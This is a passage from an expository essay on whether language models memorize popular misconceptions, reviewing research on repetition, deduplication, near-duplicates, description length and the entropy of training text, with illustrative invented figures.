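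These results make the 10,000 occurrences in the example look less impressive. In the long run by Gu and colleagues, each biography appeared about once in every 170 million tokens. A saying that occurs 10,000 times in 15 trillion tokens appears once in every 1.5 billion, so it is about nine times rarer. An 8-billion-parameter model has over a hundred times as many parameters as the network in that experiment, which should lower the threshold, but we can't conclude from the arithmetic alone that it would store the saying. The most famous misconceptions probably occur much more often. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a fact as familiar as the capital of the United States might appear a million times in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

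Popular factoids are also short, so each can come up more often in the same amount of text. Gu and colleagues used this effect to get networks to memorize more facts, by adding compact restatements of the biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li ran an experiment that closely resembles the contrast between one-off errors and popular falsehoods. One-eighth of the training text was useful biographies, each appearing 100 times. The other seven-eighths described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that most never appeared twice. The networks learned practically nothing about these people, yet the networks' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. When the seven-eighths instead described the same 1,000 people over and over, that capacity didn't fall at all.

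So the original argument is right that scattered information takes many bits to encode, but the rebuttal is right that repeated information is an exception. Neither experiment involved false statements, but the same should hold for them because the prediction loss has no term for truth. A model may therefore store a famous falsehood and leave out an obscure truth. For example, a small network might store the ten-percent saying but not the birthplace of a minor politician, even if every text that mentions the birthplace gets it right.

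### Where training differs from an ideal coder

An ideal coder would compare every possible model and choose the one that gave the shortest total code length. Gradient descent doesn't do this, and the training loss doesn't count the bits needed to state the parameters.

Researchers can still estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) points out that straightforward codes for the parameters of deep networks are highly inefficient. Prequential coding, which never transmits the parameters, usually gives much shorter descriptions. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), it encoded the labels of a standard collection of handwritten digits in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length. A method that transmits the parameters more directly took six times as many bits.

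Under this accounting, an entry takes more bits if the network learns it slowly. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) measures the bits needed to describe a model as the area between its learning curve and the loss it finally reaches. Suppose the surprisal of the ten-percent sentence falls steadily from 30 bits to 3 over its first 100 occurrences. The excess over 3 bits averages 13.5, so the entry effectively takes 1,350 bits instead of 100. The total for 10,000 occurrences rises only from 30,100 bits to 31,350. Slow learning would make a much bigger difference for a falsehood that occurs 50 times, because the network would still be learning it when the text ran out. The number of repetitions a network needs in practice has to be measured in experiments on memorization.

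Training can also favor what a network learns quickly over what has the shortest description. Song and Ye trained networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. A network could memorize the answers in its training set or learn the rule that produces them. An ideal coder would use the rule once it was shorter than the list of answers. Some small networks learned the rule straight away, even though they could have memorized the answers. Larger networks tended to memorize first and learn the rule later, a delay known as grokking. The network size at which this delay appeared was closely related to the size at which memorizing random data became faster than learning the rule.

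This weakens both sides of the dispute. Defenders of the original argument can't assume that a network will replace a list of errors with a compact account of the world as soon as that account is shorter than the list. The rebuttal has a similar problem, since training may not find a short encoding of a falsehood even if one exists.

Training settings also affect how much capacity a network needs to store facts. Basareh and colleagues gave networks some facts that followed from others. For instance, if one person is a sibling of another, the reverse is also true. When the researchers searched thoroughly for good settings, the networks needed less capacity for these facts than for unrelated ones. The difference disappeared when they adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, even though the data contained the same regularity.

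A network also may not keep what it has stored. Halfway through some of their runs, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the training sequences with new ones. The networks learned the new sequences faster than the old ones, in some cases after a single presentation, but by the end they had forgotten the original set. An ideal coder keeps an entry as long as the full collection of text justifies it, but in gradient training, later text can overwrite the entry. A falsehood that was popular only in one part of the data may therefore not survive.

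Trained models don't preserve everything in their training text. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* that models retain only the information relevant to their training objective. Both the ten-percent saying and the way the brain works are relevant to predicting text, because people write the saying and the way the brain works affects many other things they write.

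### Three models of the same text

Comparing three models of the same collection of text can show whether falsehoods that take few bits to encode push a model toward believing them. The truth-only model represents how people use their brains and has no entry for the saying that they use only ten percent. The truth-plus-list model represents the same facts and adds a list of false claims that people make. The falsehood-as-fact model represents the ten-percent claim as a fact about brains and uses it to predict everything else.

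Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the collection contains the saying 10,000 times and also has 1,000 passages that depend on the truth, such as a report of a small stroke that left someone unable to speak, or a description of surgeons mapping a patient's brain before removing a tumor. The relevant words in each passage take 10 bits to encode given the truth, and 15 bits given the assumption that most of the brain is idle. Storing the truth takes 100 bits, storing the saying takes another 100, and marking the saying as something that people say takes 20 more.

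| Model | Storage | 10,000 occurrences of the saying | 1,000 passages that depend on the truth | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 100 | 300,000 | 10,000 | 310,100 |
| Truth plus list | 220 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,220 |
| Falsehood as fact | 100 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 45,100 |

The truth-only model does by far the worst, so the rebuttal is right that a preference for short descriptions strongly favors storing the saying. But the entry saves exactly the same number of bits on the 10,000 occurrences in both models that have it. Shortening the entry would help both equally and leave the gap between the falsehood-as-fact model and the truth-plus-list model unchanged. That gap depends on the other passages, where treating the saying as a fact makes prediction worse.

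The falsehood-as-fact model could reduce this penalty by storing exceptions. It could record, for example, that strokes in small areas still have serious effects and that scans still show activity throughout the brain. Each exception takes up bits, and after enough of them the model would contain most of the truth in a clumsier form.

The table leaves out the bits needed to predict whether a particular text will repeat the saying or contradict it. The truth-plus-list model also has to recognize the kind of text in which the saying belongs, and 20 bits may be too few for that. Some evidence suggests that networks can learn such distinctions. In the experiment with 100 million rarely mentioned people, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, without telling the networks what the token meant. The loss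 of capacity fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so the networks had learned to treat the marked text differently.

But 100 bits is probably too high an estimate for the truth, because much of it follows from what a model already represents about strokes, scans and surgery. Experiments by Basareh and colleagues suggest that such facts can take less capacity.

The advantage of the truth-plus-list model depends on how much text the truth affects. In the example, it uses 120 more bits of storage than the falsehood-as-fact model and saves 5 bits on each passage that depends on the truth, so the two are equal at 24 such passages. Writing about the brain contains far more than that. By contrast, hardly any other text depends on the fact that the line in *Casablanca* is "Play it, Sam" and not "Play it again, Sam". For an isolated error like this, a model that takes the falsehood as fact uses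 almost no extra bits, so the pressure toward a short description does little to favor the correct line.

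## How does repetition lead a model to memorize text?

Passages such as software licenses, advertisements and news agency stories can appear on hundreds of websites, and language models learn some of them well enough to recite them. Researchers have measured how this memorization depends on the number of copies, mostly out of concern for privacy and copyright. The studies below help to show how often a falsehood has to appear before a model stores its wording, although they weren't about misconceptions.

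Most of the studies use one of two measurements. A recall test gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training text and checks whether the model continues with the same words. A membership test compares the probability the model assigns to a training passage with the probability it assigns to similar passages that were not in its training text. Membership tests can detect traces of a passage that are too weak for the model to reproduce it.

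### Removing copies

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four collections of text for repeated material. One was C4, which contains about 360 million web documents. Its creators had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times.

Lee and colleagues made two cleaned versions of C4. They removed near-duplicate documents from one and repeated runs of at least 50 tokens from the other. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version and another on the original, then had each model generate 100,000 samples without a prompt. After one pass through the original C4, 1.9% of the tokens the model generated were in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from its training text. The figures for the cleaned versions were 0.19% and 0.14%, respectively.

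The copies therefore seem to have caused most of the recitation. Networks trained without the copies predicted other writing about as well as networks trained with them, and sometimes better.

Much of the repeated text came from computer-generated pages that differed only in details such as names, places and dates. Lee and colleagues say that people rarely express an idea in identical words in two documents unless one copied the other or both quote a shared source. The saying about broken mirrors would count as a shared source because writers know it by heart.

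### How recall rises with the number of copies

In 2022, two groups studied how the number of copies of a passage affects memorization. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel examined how often models emit duplicated passages, to explain why attempts to extract training text succeed. Carlini, Lee and colleagues, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, instead prompted models with the beginning of each passage, which brings out memorized text that might never appear in ordinary use.

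Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages, computer code and other material. They sorted passages from the Pile by how many times they occurred, from 2 to about 900, and took 1,000 passages of each length from each range of counts. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and counted a success only if it produced those 50 exactly.

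The share of passages that the models completed rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The 400 extra copies from 400 to 800 therefore raised the share about as much as the 50 extra copies from 50 to 100. The models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times. With a 150-token prompt, the model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times.

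A tenfold increase in parameters also raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450.

Some of these passages were easy to guess because they were number sequences or common phrases. To see how many, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of GPT-Neo's successes depended on memorized text.

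The test can also miss stored text. Some passages failed despite occurring thousands of times, and in many of these cases the model had changed only characters that didn't affect the meaning. For example, writing "10%" where the training text had "ten percent" would count as a failure. In other cases, the model reproduced a different document than expected. In one comparison of passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the Pile.

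Carlini and colleagues also tested the three networks from the deduplication study, counting how often each passage had occurred in C4 before cleaning. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, removing repeated runs of tokens reduced the share the network could reproduce from 3.6% to 1.2%. But the benefit disappeared above about 100 copies. The researchers suggest that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some copies. If a passage has 50,000 copies and cleaning removes 99% of them, 500 remain.

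Some of the missed copies may have been near-duplicates, which a count of exact copies leaves out. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found in *Mosaic Memory* that almost 30% of repeated passages in the Pile also had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed. A tenth had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. GPT-Neo's training data therefore often contained more copies and near-copies of a passage than the count suggested.

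Passages that occur often may differ from rarer ones in other ways too. When Carlini and colleagues tested T5, a model trained to fill in missing words, it did better on passages with 138–158 copies than on those with 159–196. Most of the passages in the lower range were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict. To separate the effects of repetition and content, researchers have to insert the copies themselves.

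### Planting passages in the training text

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100 passages in 100 public-domain books, one per book, and kept another 100 for comparison. A separate language model had written the passages, each 100 tokens long. The researchers then trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model on the books for one pass, and repeated the experiment with different numbers of copies of each passage.

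Their membership test scored each passage by how familiar it seemed to the model. By chance, a planted passage would score as more familiar than an unplanted one 50% of the time. It did so 61% of the time with one copy of each planted passage and 96% of the time with ten copies.

The same ten copies had a much weaker effect on recall. Shilov and colleagues gave the model the first half of a planted passage and scored how similar its continuation was to the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity was 0.12 after one copy and 0.21 after ten. A model with 2.7 billion parameters reached 0.34 after ten copies. So a passage can clearly affect a model's probabilities long before the model can recite it.

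We can't tell from these experiments how many copies of a falsehood a model generally needs to memorize it. A GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters scored only 61% on the membership test after ten copies, the same as the larger model after one. When the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, the larger model scored nearly perfectly on passages with more than six copies. They also note that the length and predictability of a passage affect how well a model memorizes it.

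The books made up only 8.8 million tokens, so a passage with ten copies appeared on average once every 880,000 tokens. The ten-percent saying, at the frequency assumed in the earlier example, would be about 1,700 times rarer. Research on copyright traps suggests that memorization can require many more repetitions. A copyright trap is an unusual passage that an author hides in a web page to test later whether a model trained on the page. According to Shilov and colleagues, earlier traps of 100 tokens produced meaningful memorization only when repeated 1,000 times.

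### Copies with a few words changed

The 2024 version of the mosaic-memory research was a narrower paper about copyright traps. Deduplication would remove 1,000 identical traps, so the researchers tried varying the wording. Their membership test scored 90% with ten exact copies and still scored 87% when they changed four tokens in each repetition. They could also spread the four changes evenly through the trap, so that no run of 50 identical tokens was left for deduplication to find.

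The 2026 version asks more generally how much an altered copy contributes to the memorization of the original passage. Shilov and colleagues planted one exact copy of each passage along with nine altered copies, and ran the membership test on the original wording. They then looked up how many exact copies would have produced the same score. If that number is m and the total number of planted copies is n, an altered copy is worth

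ρ = (m − 1) / (n − 1)

exact copies. The formula subtracts 1 from each number because every set includes one exact copy. In one run with ten of the 100 tokens replaced, the score matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so each altered copy was worth 5.36/9, or about 0.6.

| How each altered copy differed from the 100-token original | Value in exact copies (ρ) |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 tokens | 0.83 |
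| 5 tokens replaced by ones that fit the sentence | about 0.8 |
| 10 tokens replaced by ones that fit | 0.60–0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced by random ones | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced by random ones | 0.43 |
| 50 tokens replaced by ones that fit | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The ranges for 10 and 50 replacements cover four models from different developers, and the other results come from GPT-Neo. The pattern also held for nearly nonsensical passages.

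Shilov and colleagues' main result is that an altered copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 as much to memorization as an exact copy. Paraphrases contributed much less. Putting 15 random tokens in a 100-token passage badly damages its meaning, but copies altered this way still contributed more than any of the paraphrases, which kept the meaning and changed the words. The paraphrases that shared the most four-token runs with the original also contributed the most. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared about 29 such runs on average, Mistral's about 16 and Llama's about 8. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memorization depends mostly on overlapping words and much less on shared meaning.

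Imperial College London's own summary, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), states that modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies. That is true of text with a few words changed, but not of the paraphrases in this experiment.

These results make the rebuttal's first premise easier to satisfy. People who edit a chain message usually leave most of its words unchanged, so each version should help a model memorize the others. But if parents each put the belief about sugar in their own words, the remarks should do little to help a model memorize any one of them.

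### Texts that share only their meaning

More capable models may respond differently to changes in wording. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, studied this using gradients. When a network trains on a text, the gradient determines how to adjust each parameter to make that text more probable. If two texts have gradients pointing in nearly the same direction, training on either changes the network in nearly the same way.

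Kazdan and colleagues translated 1,000 educational web texts into Chinese, French and German. They also made versions with missing words, wrong characters or every other letter capitalized. In weaker models, the gradients for a text and some of its altered versions were no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. These gradients depended mainly on surface features, such as language or capitalization. In more capable models, a text and its translation produced clearly similar gradients. This similarity grew during training and appeared after fewer steps in larger models.

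So for a capable model, a translation acts partly like another copy of the original. Kazdan and colleagues express this as the number of independent examples that a set of texts is worth. If n texts are drawn at random from K equally common meanings, that number is approximately

n / (1 + a(n − 1)/K)

where a is the share of the variation in gradients that comes from meaning and not from wording. Suppose that 10,000 texts express 1,000 meanings. If a model responds only to wording, a is 0 and the texts are worth 10,000 examples. If a is 0.5, they are worth about 1,670, and if a is 1, about 910. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions, such as that texts with different meanings have unrelated gradients.

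This result need not contradict the finding that paraphrases contribute little, because the two studies measured different effects. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a paraphrase makes one particular passage more probable, while Kazdan and colleagues tested whether two versions of a text change the parameters in similar ways. A hundred differently worded remarks about sugar might strengthen a model's association between sugar and wild behavior without making the model more likely to produce any one of those remarks.

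Model size may also explain some of the difference. Shilov and colleagues briefly trained existing models further, using none with more than 2.7 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning. Their smallest model gave slightly more weight to near-duplicates, relative to exact copies, than their larger ones did. They suggest that small models depend more on surface patterns, which fits what Kazdan and colleagues found.

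Neither study shows that a capable model remembers a claim better after seeing it in many wordings. Kazdan and colleagues compared translations and damaged text, but not paraphrases in the same language. They also trained small networks on limited pools of documents to see how repetition affects learning. They used exact repeats in place of translations because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognize translations.

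There is also evidence that models don't always combine different versions of the same information. According to *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a model may fail to connect a fact in English with the same fact in Swahili. In the worst case, it learns a separate representation for each version, which uses up capacity. However, Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed no more capacity for 40 wordings of a biography than for one.

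If capable models do learn loosely worded misconceptions from many texts, the same ability would help them learn truths that people express in many ways.

### Why deduplication leaves short claims in place

Developers now commonly remove repeated text before training, but popular falsehoods may still benefit from repetition. For long passages, removing duplicates can greatly reduce memorization. Carlini and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models trained on deduplicated text. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than even the smallest GPT-Neo model. The two training collections also differed in content, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the effect came from deduplication.

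Many long passages are still repeated after duplicate documents are removed. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose creators had removed almost half of the original data as duplicate documents. More than 700,000 passages still occurred at least 1,000 times each. The researchers chose 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched 5% of the collection for near-duplicates. Scaling up the results, they estimated that each passage had an average of about 4,000 near-duplicates that differed by at most 14 edits. If each near-duplicate contributes at least 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and their effects add up, together they contribute as much as at least 2,400 exact copies.

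Removing every repeated run of 50 tokens would still leave each passage with about 2,500 near-duplicates that differ from it by at most 20 edits. Many come from templates, such as the one used for Wikipedia's articles on French communes, where only the name and a few details change.

A short claim is even harder to remove. For example, the common misconception "You lose most of your body heat through your head" is ten words long. Suppose that each word is one token and that the sentence appears in 5,000 otherwise unrelated articles, including a hiking guide, a knitting blog and a page of advice for new parents. Lee and colleagues' two methods would treat these articles as follows.

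1. The document-level method represents each article as the set of all its five-token runs. An average C4 document has 486 tokens and therefore 482 such runs. The claim accounts for six of them.
2. The method estimates the Jaccard index of two articles, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. If the hiking guide and the knitting blog share only the claim, their index is 6/958, or about 0.006.
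3. The chance that the method flags two articles with index s as a possible match is 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. This is 99.5% when s is 0.8, but only about 1 in 2,300 when s is 0.5. At 0.006 it is so close to zero that no pair among the 5,000 articles would ever be flagged, and all the articles stay.
4. The substring method joins all the documents into one enormous sequence and makes a list of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Identical passages end up next to each other in the list, so a program can find repeats by comparing neighbors.
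5. The 5,000 copies of the claim do end up next to each other. But the matching text stops after ten tokens, because the hiking guide goes on to discuss hats and the parenting page goes on to newborn babies. The method removes only matches of at least 50 tokens, so it leaves every copy in place.

Other methods can catch some short claims. The original cleaning of C4 removed repeated paragraphs, so it could remove the sentence when it stood alone as a paragraph. An 80-word hoax message that people paste unchanged is long enough for the substring method to find. Deduplication may therefore reduce the number of copied hoaxes in the training text but leave nearly all the sayings and factoids.

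Developers could lower the threshold from 50 tokens to ten, but the method would then delete a lot of ordinary language along with the misconceptions. Phrases such as "at the end of the day, it is up to you" also occur in thousands of unrelated articles. Shilov and colleagues warn that removing repeated passages aggressively can make documents incoherent and discard valuable text.

Deduplication can also remove important context. Lee and colleagues point out that attributions often recur across documents, so a model could learn the content without its source if deduplication removes the attribution. The same might happen to corrections. If a fact-checking site printed a standard 60-word notice under every false claim, the substring method would remove the notice from many pages as repeated text but leave the claims.

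A model might still be able to produce a passage even after every exact match is removed from its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes problems with using shared runs of tokens to decide whether a text was in the training set.

### From long passages to single sentences

This research is hard to apply to misconceptions, mainly because most of them are too short for the tests it used. Lee and colleagues counted output as memorized only if it belonged to a copied run of at least 50 tokens. Carlini and colleagues also required 50 exact tokens, because that is well over the length of a typical English sentence. Shilov and colleagues planted passages of 100 tokens.

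A short sentence should be easier to recite in one respect, because the model has fewer chances to go wrong. If the model's first choice had a 95% chance of being right at each token, it would complete 50 tokens in a row only about 8% of the time. It would finish the sentence about body heat from its first three words, which takes seven more tokens, about 70% of the time. Failure on a 50-token test therefore doesn't show that a model would fail on a saying.

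But a short sentence also gives the model less context for predicting the next words. "You lose most" could be the start of a sentence about money or hair. GPT-Neo reproduced twice as many passages when given 450 tokens of context as when given 50. The text before a saying also varies from one article to the next, whereas much of the text before a passage in a copied license or advertisement is copied along with it.

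It's also hard to tell memorization of a popular saying from ordinary prediction. Carlini and colleagues could use GPT-2 for comparison because it hadn't been trained on the Pile. Nearly every large collection of web text must contain the sentence about body heat, so for a similar comparison researchers would have to remove the sentence from a collection and train a model on the rest.

One experiment by Shilov and colleagues is closer to the case of a short saying. They cut the extra copies of each 100-token passage into blocks and scattered the blocks through the training text, so the model was unlikely to see two blocks from the same passage together. With 20-token blocks, each scattered copy had the same effect on memorization as 0.48 intact copies. With ten-token blocks, about the length of the claim about body heat, the figure was 0.31.

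The membership test covered the whole passage, including the transitions between blocks, which the model couldn't have learned from scattered blocks. The figure of 0.31 may therefore understate how well the model learned the blocks. A model can evidently retain something of short runs of words even when the surrounding text changes each time, although the experiment didn't test whether the model could finish a ten-token block from its first few words.

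## Is low-entropy text easier to memorize?

The third step of the rebuttal is that text people repeat in the same words is easy to predict, so its entropy is low. Experiments conflict on whether models therefore memorize such text easily, partly because researchers measured the entropy of different things and defined memorization differently.

### Entropy of what?

"Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is a common misconception, but lightning often hits the same tall building more than once. Suppose that 80% of writers who begin a sentence with "Lightning never strikes" finish it with "the same place twice". A model that has learned this proportion needs 0.32 bits to encode the ending. Suppose also that writers finish a sentence beginning "Last night, lightning struck" in 100 equally common ways, such as "a barn" or "the golf club". A model that has learned those proportions needs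 6.64 bits to encode each ending.

Both figures are surprisals, and each describes one particular string. Uncertainty is the average surprisal of everything that might follow a prompt, weighted by probability. After "Last night, lightning struck", it is also 6.64 bits, because all 100 endings are equally likely. After "Lightning never strikes", it depends on what the other 20% of writers put too. If they divide evenly among 20 other endings, each of those endings has a probability of 1% and a surprisal of 6.64 bits, and the uncertainty is about 1.6 bits.

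The entropy of a source is an average over all the text it produces. A weather forum may contain the saying about lightning hundreds of times and still have high entropy, because what its members will discuss next is hard to predict.

All of these quantities also depend on what the predictor has already learned. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) contrasts compression programs that start with a blank slate with language models, which learn the patterns of a language in advance. Zlib, a common file compressor, starts with a blank slate and saves space mainly by replacing repeated strings with short references. It can't shorten the saying about lightning, which has only 44 characters and hardly any repetition, but a language model that has stored the saying can encode it in a few bits.

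### Evidence that models recall predictable text better

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, sampled up to 300,000 passages from the training text of each of several open models. They gave the model 100 tokens of a passage and compared the next 50 tokens it produced with the original. Their "memorization score" is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one version into the other. Despite the name, a high score means poor recall, and a score of 0 means a perfect copy.

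For individual passages, the correlation between entropy and this score was only about 0.6. Huang and colleagues then pooled all the passages with the same score and calculated each pool's entropy from how often each token occurred in it. This entropy rose almost linearly with the score, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.97 in four models, so the passages that models recalled best came from the pools with the lowest entropy. Because the pattern appears only after pooling, it doesn't predict whether a model will recall a particular passage, as the researchers acknowledge.

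Their entropy also does not depend on word order. "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" has seven different words, so it gets 2.8 bits per word, the maximum for a seven-word sentence. The same words in a scrambled order get the same value, although no reader could predict them. When Huang and colleagues compressed the pools with zlib, which is sensitive to word order, the correlation was only −0.26. The entropy result seems to come largely from vocabulary, since the passages that one model reproduced perfectly contained only about 1,000 different tokens.

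Huang and colleagues repeated the test with questions from LiveBench, which were published too late for the model to have memorized them, and found the same straight line, with a correlation of 0.965. In one case, the model continued a table of zeros and got all but two tokens right. The correlation must therefore partly reflect how easy the text is to guess. Memorization probably still made some difference, because scores between 0 and 10 were rarer for the LiveBench text.

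Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for the premise in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They studied distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger model's predictions, and for comparison also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model in the ordinary way. They trained it three times on a million passages of web text, with different random settings each time. The model learned to reproduce 50 tokens exactly for about 0.17% of the passages, and many of the same passages recurred in all three runs. These recurring passages had a smaller compressed size under zlib than a comparison set of 25,000 others, and lower perplexity, a measure that rises with the average surprisal per token.

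The perplexity result is partly circular, because memorizing a passage lowers its perplexity. The zlib result doesn't have this problem. Borkar and colleagues point out that their web text contained no duplicate sequences, so repetition within it can't explain why some passages were easier to memorize. However, the model had already trained on the Pile, which may have contained text similar to some of the passages.

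A small compressed size wasn't enough for a model to memorize a passage. When the researchers trained models from two other families, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, on the same text, no passage was memorized by more than one family. Yet the ranking of passages by compressed size was nearly the same with all three families' tokenizers, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. Each family seems to have memorized its own small selection of the simple passages.

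Ordinary training also led the small model to memorize some text that was hard for it to predict. The distilled model memorized 706 passages, less than half as many as the small model with ordinary training. Both that model and the large model had also memorized 676 of the 706. The distilled model did not memorize hundreds of other passages about which a model of its size remained uncertain. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the actual next token a high probability, however uncertain the model was, so low entropy makes memorization more likely but isn't required.

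### Evidence that predictable text is harder to memorize

In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models on random letters, so that only memorization could improve on guessing from letter frequencies. Their main experiments used strings of 1,024 letters from alphabets of 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 letters, and each model trained on the same string 100 times.

Most models went through two phases. In the first, a model learned which letters occurred in the string, and its accuracy rose to the level of random guessing, which is 50% for a two-letter alphabet and about 4% for 26 letters. In the second, it learned which letter came at each position. Accuracy was much lower for strings with a 26-letter alphabet at the start of this phase, but they were among the first that the models learned perfectly. A Pythia model with a billion parameters still hadn't fully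 learned the strings with two-letter and four-letter alphabets after 100 repetitions.

To check that entropy rather than alphabet size was responsible, the researchers made strings that could contain all 26 letters but were mostly "a". Models guessed these better at first but then memorized them more slowly, as they had with strings from small alphabets.

One possible explanation is that a few letters identify a position better in a high-entropy string than in a low-entropy one. An alphabet of 26 letters allows 17,576 different three-letter runs, so most of the runs in a 1,024-letter string occur only once, and each can be a cue for the next letter. A two-letter alphabet allows only eight such runs, and each occurs about 128 times, sometimes followed by one letter and sometimes by the other. Speicher and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, but they also found that making short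 runs more predictive did not by itself make a string easier to memorize.

Speicher and colleagues conclude that models don't store strings by compressing them, because the more compressible strings took longer to learn. This counts against inferring that a model will learn a falsehood quickly because its code length is short. But the experiment measured how quickly models learned each string, not how much capacity they used to store it. A string of 1,024 random letters contains 1,024 bits if the alphabet has two letters and about 4,800 bits if it has 26. A model might learn the second string sooner and still use more capacity to store it. Speicher and colleagues also say that applying their results to natural language is still an open challenge, because it's unclear how to estimate the entropy of a natural string.

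Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Beyond Frequency* that about 79% of the passages Pythia models had memorized were low in redundancy. They describe the words in such text as hard to predict from context, so this result also seems to count against the premise.

However, the paper's definition, formula and figures for redundancy are inconsistent. In the printed formula, redundancy rises with entropy, which is the reverse of the definition. The formula also can't produce a value above 2, but the reported averages are about 4.0 to 4.45. Those numbers would make sense as entropies in bits, which can't exceed 5 for the study's 32-token prompts. If that's what they are, "low redundancy" means low entropy, and the 79% figure supports the premise. According to the abstract, though, more redundant content is more memorable, which adds to the confusion.

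The sample is also unusual because Zhang and colleagues took their passages from a list of sequences that other researchers had extracted from Pythia models. The 79% figure is therefore weak evidence for either side.

### Recall and learning

Part of the conflict comes from what researchers count as memorization. Recall tests count any correct output, even if the model could have guessed it. In the experiments with random letters, a model that had finished only the first phase got half of a string drawn from a two-letter alphabet right before it had memorized any positions.

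In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, researchers trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete when given the first half. They then deleted those sequences from the training text and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences exactly.

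When the researchers also deleted every passage that shared a run of five tokens with one of the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%. Under the weaker filter, the surviving sequences included famous quotations, and when the researchers searched for the sources of a few randomly chosen sequences, they found near-duplicates for all of them. Under the stricter filter, the surviving sequences were mostly patterns that a model could continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

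Other measures count only what a model learned from the text itself. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have predicted many of the words anyway, so reciting it involves less memorization.

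Ghosh and colleagues compared three measures. The first is a form of recall, which counts a string as memorized once the model's loss on it falls below a fixed threshold. The second, counterfactual memorization, compares a model that trained on the string with one that didn't, after the same amount of training. Its score is

(L₀ − L₁) / L₀

where L₁ is the loss of the model that trained on the string and L₀ is the loss of the other model. The third, contextual memorization, uses the same formula but takes L₀ to be the lowest loss that the second model reaches at any point in its training. This is a stricter test, because the second model may continue to improve as it learns more about the language.

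The following invented figures show how recall and counterfactual memorization can disagree.

| Text | Bits without training on it | Bits after training on it | Counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "seven, eight, nine, ten, eleven, twelve" | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" | 40 | 3 | 0.93 |
| A phone number that appears once | 33 | 30 | 0.09 |

With a recall threshold of 5 bits, both the numbers and the saying would count as memorized. But training on the text saved only 1 bit for the numbers, compared with 37 for the saying.

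Ghosh and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in experiments with artificial languages. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on strings from a low-entropy language and tracked three strings of different frequencies. By the recall measure, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others after 10 and 12. The other two measures reversed the order. The frequent strings shared more grammatical rules with the rest of the language, so a model could predict them fairly well without training on them, and it took longer to improve on those predictions. The order was different in at least one other language.

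They also compared a low-entropy language with a high-entropy one at the point in training when the model predicted new strings best. Judged by recall with a fixed threshold, nearly every string in the low-entropy language was memorized and none in the high-entropy language was. Judged by the other measures, nearly every string in the high-entropy language was memorized, but only some in the low-entropy one were. A researcher could therefore use the same models to argue that low entropy helps or hinders memorization, depending on the measure.

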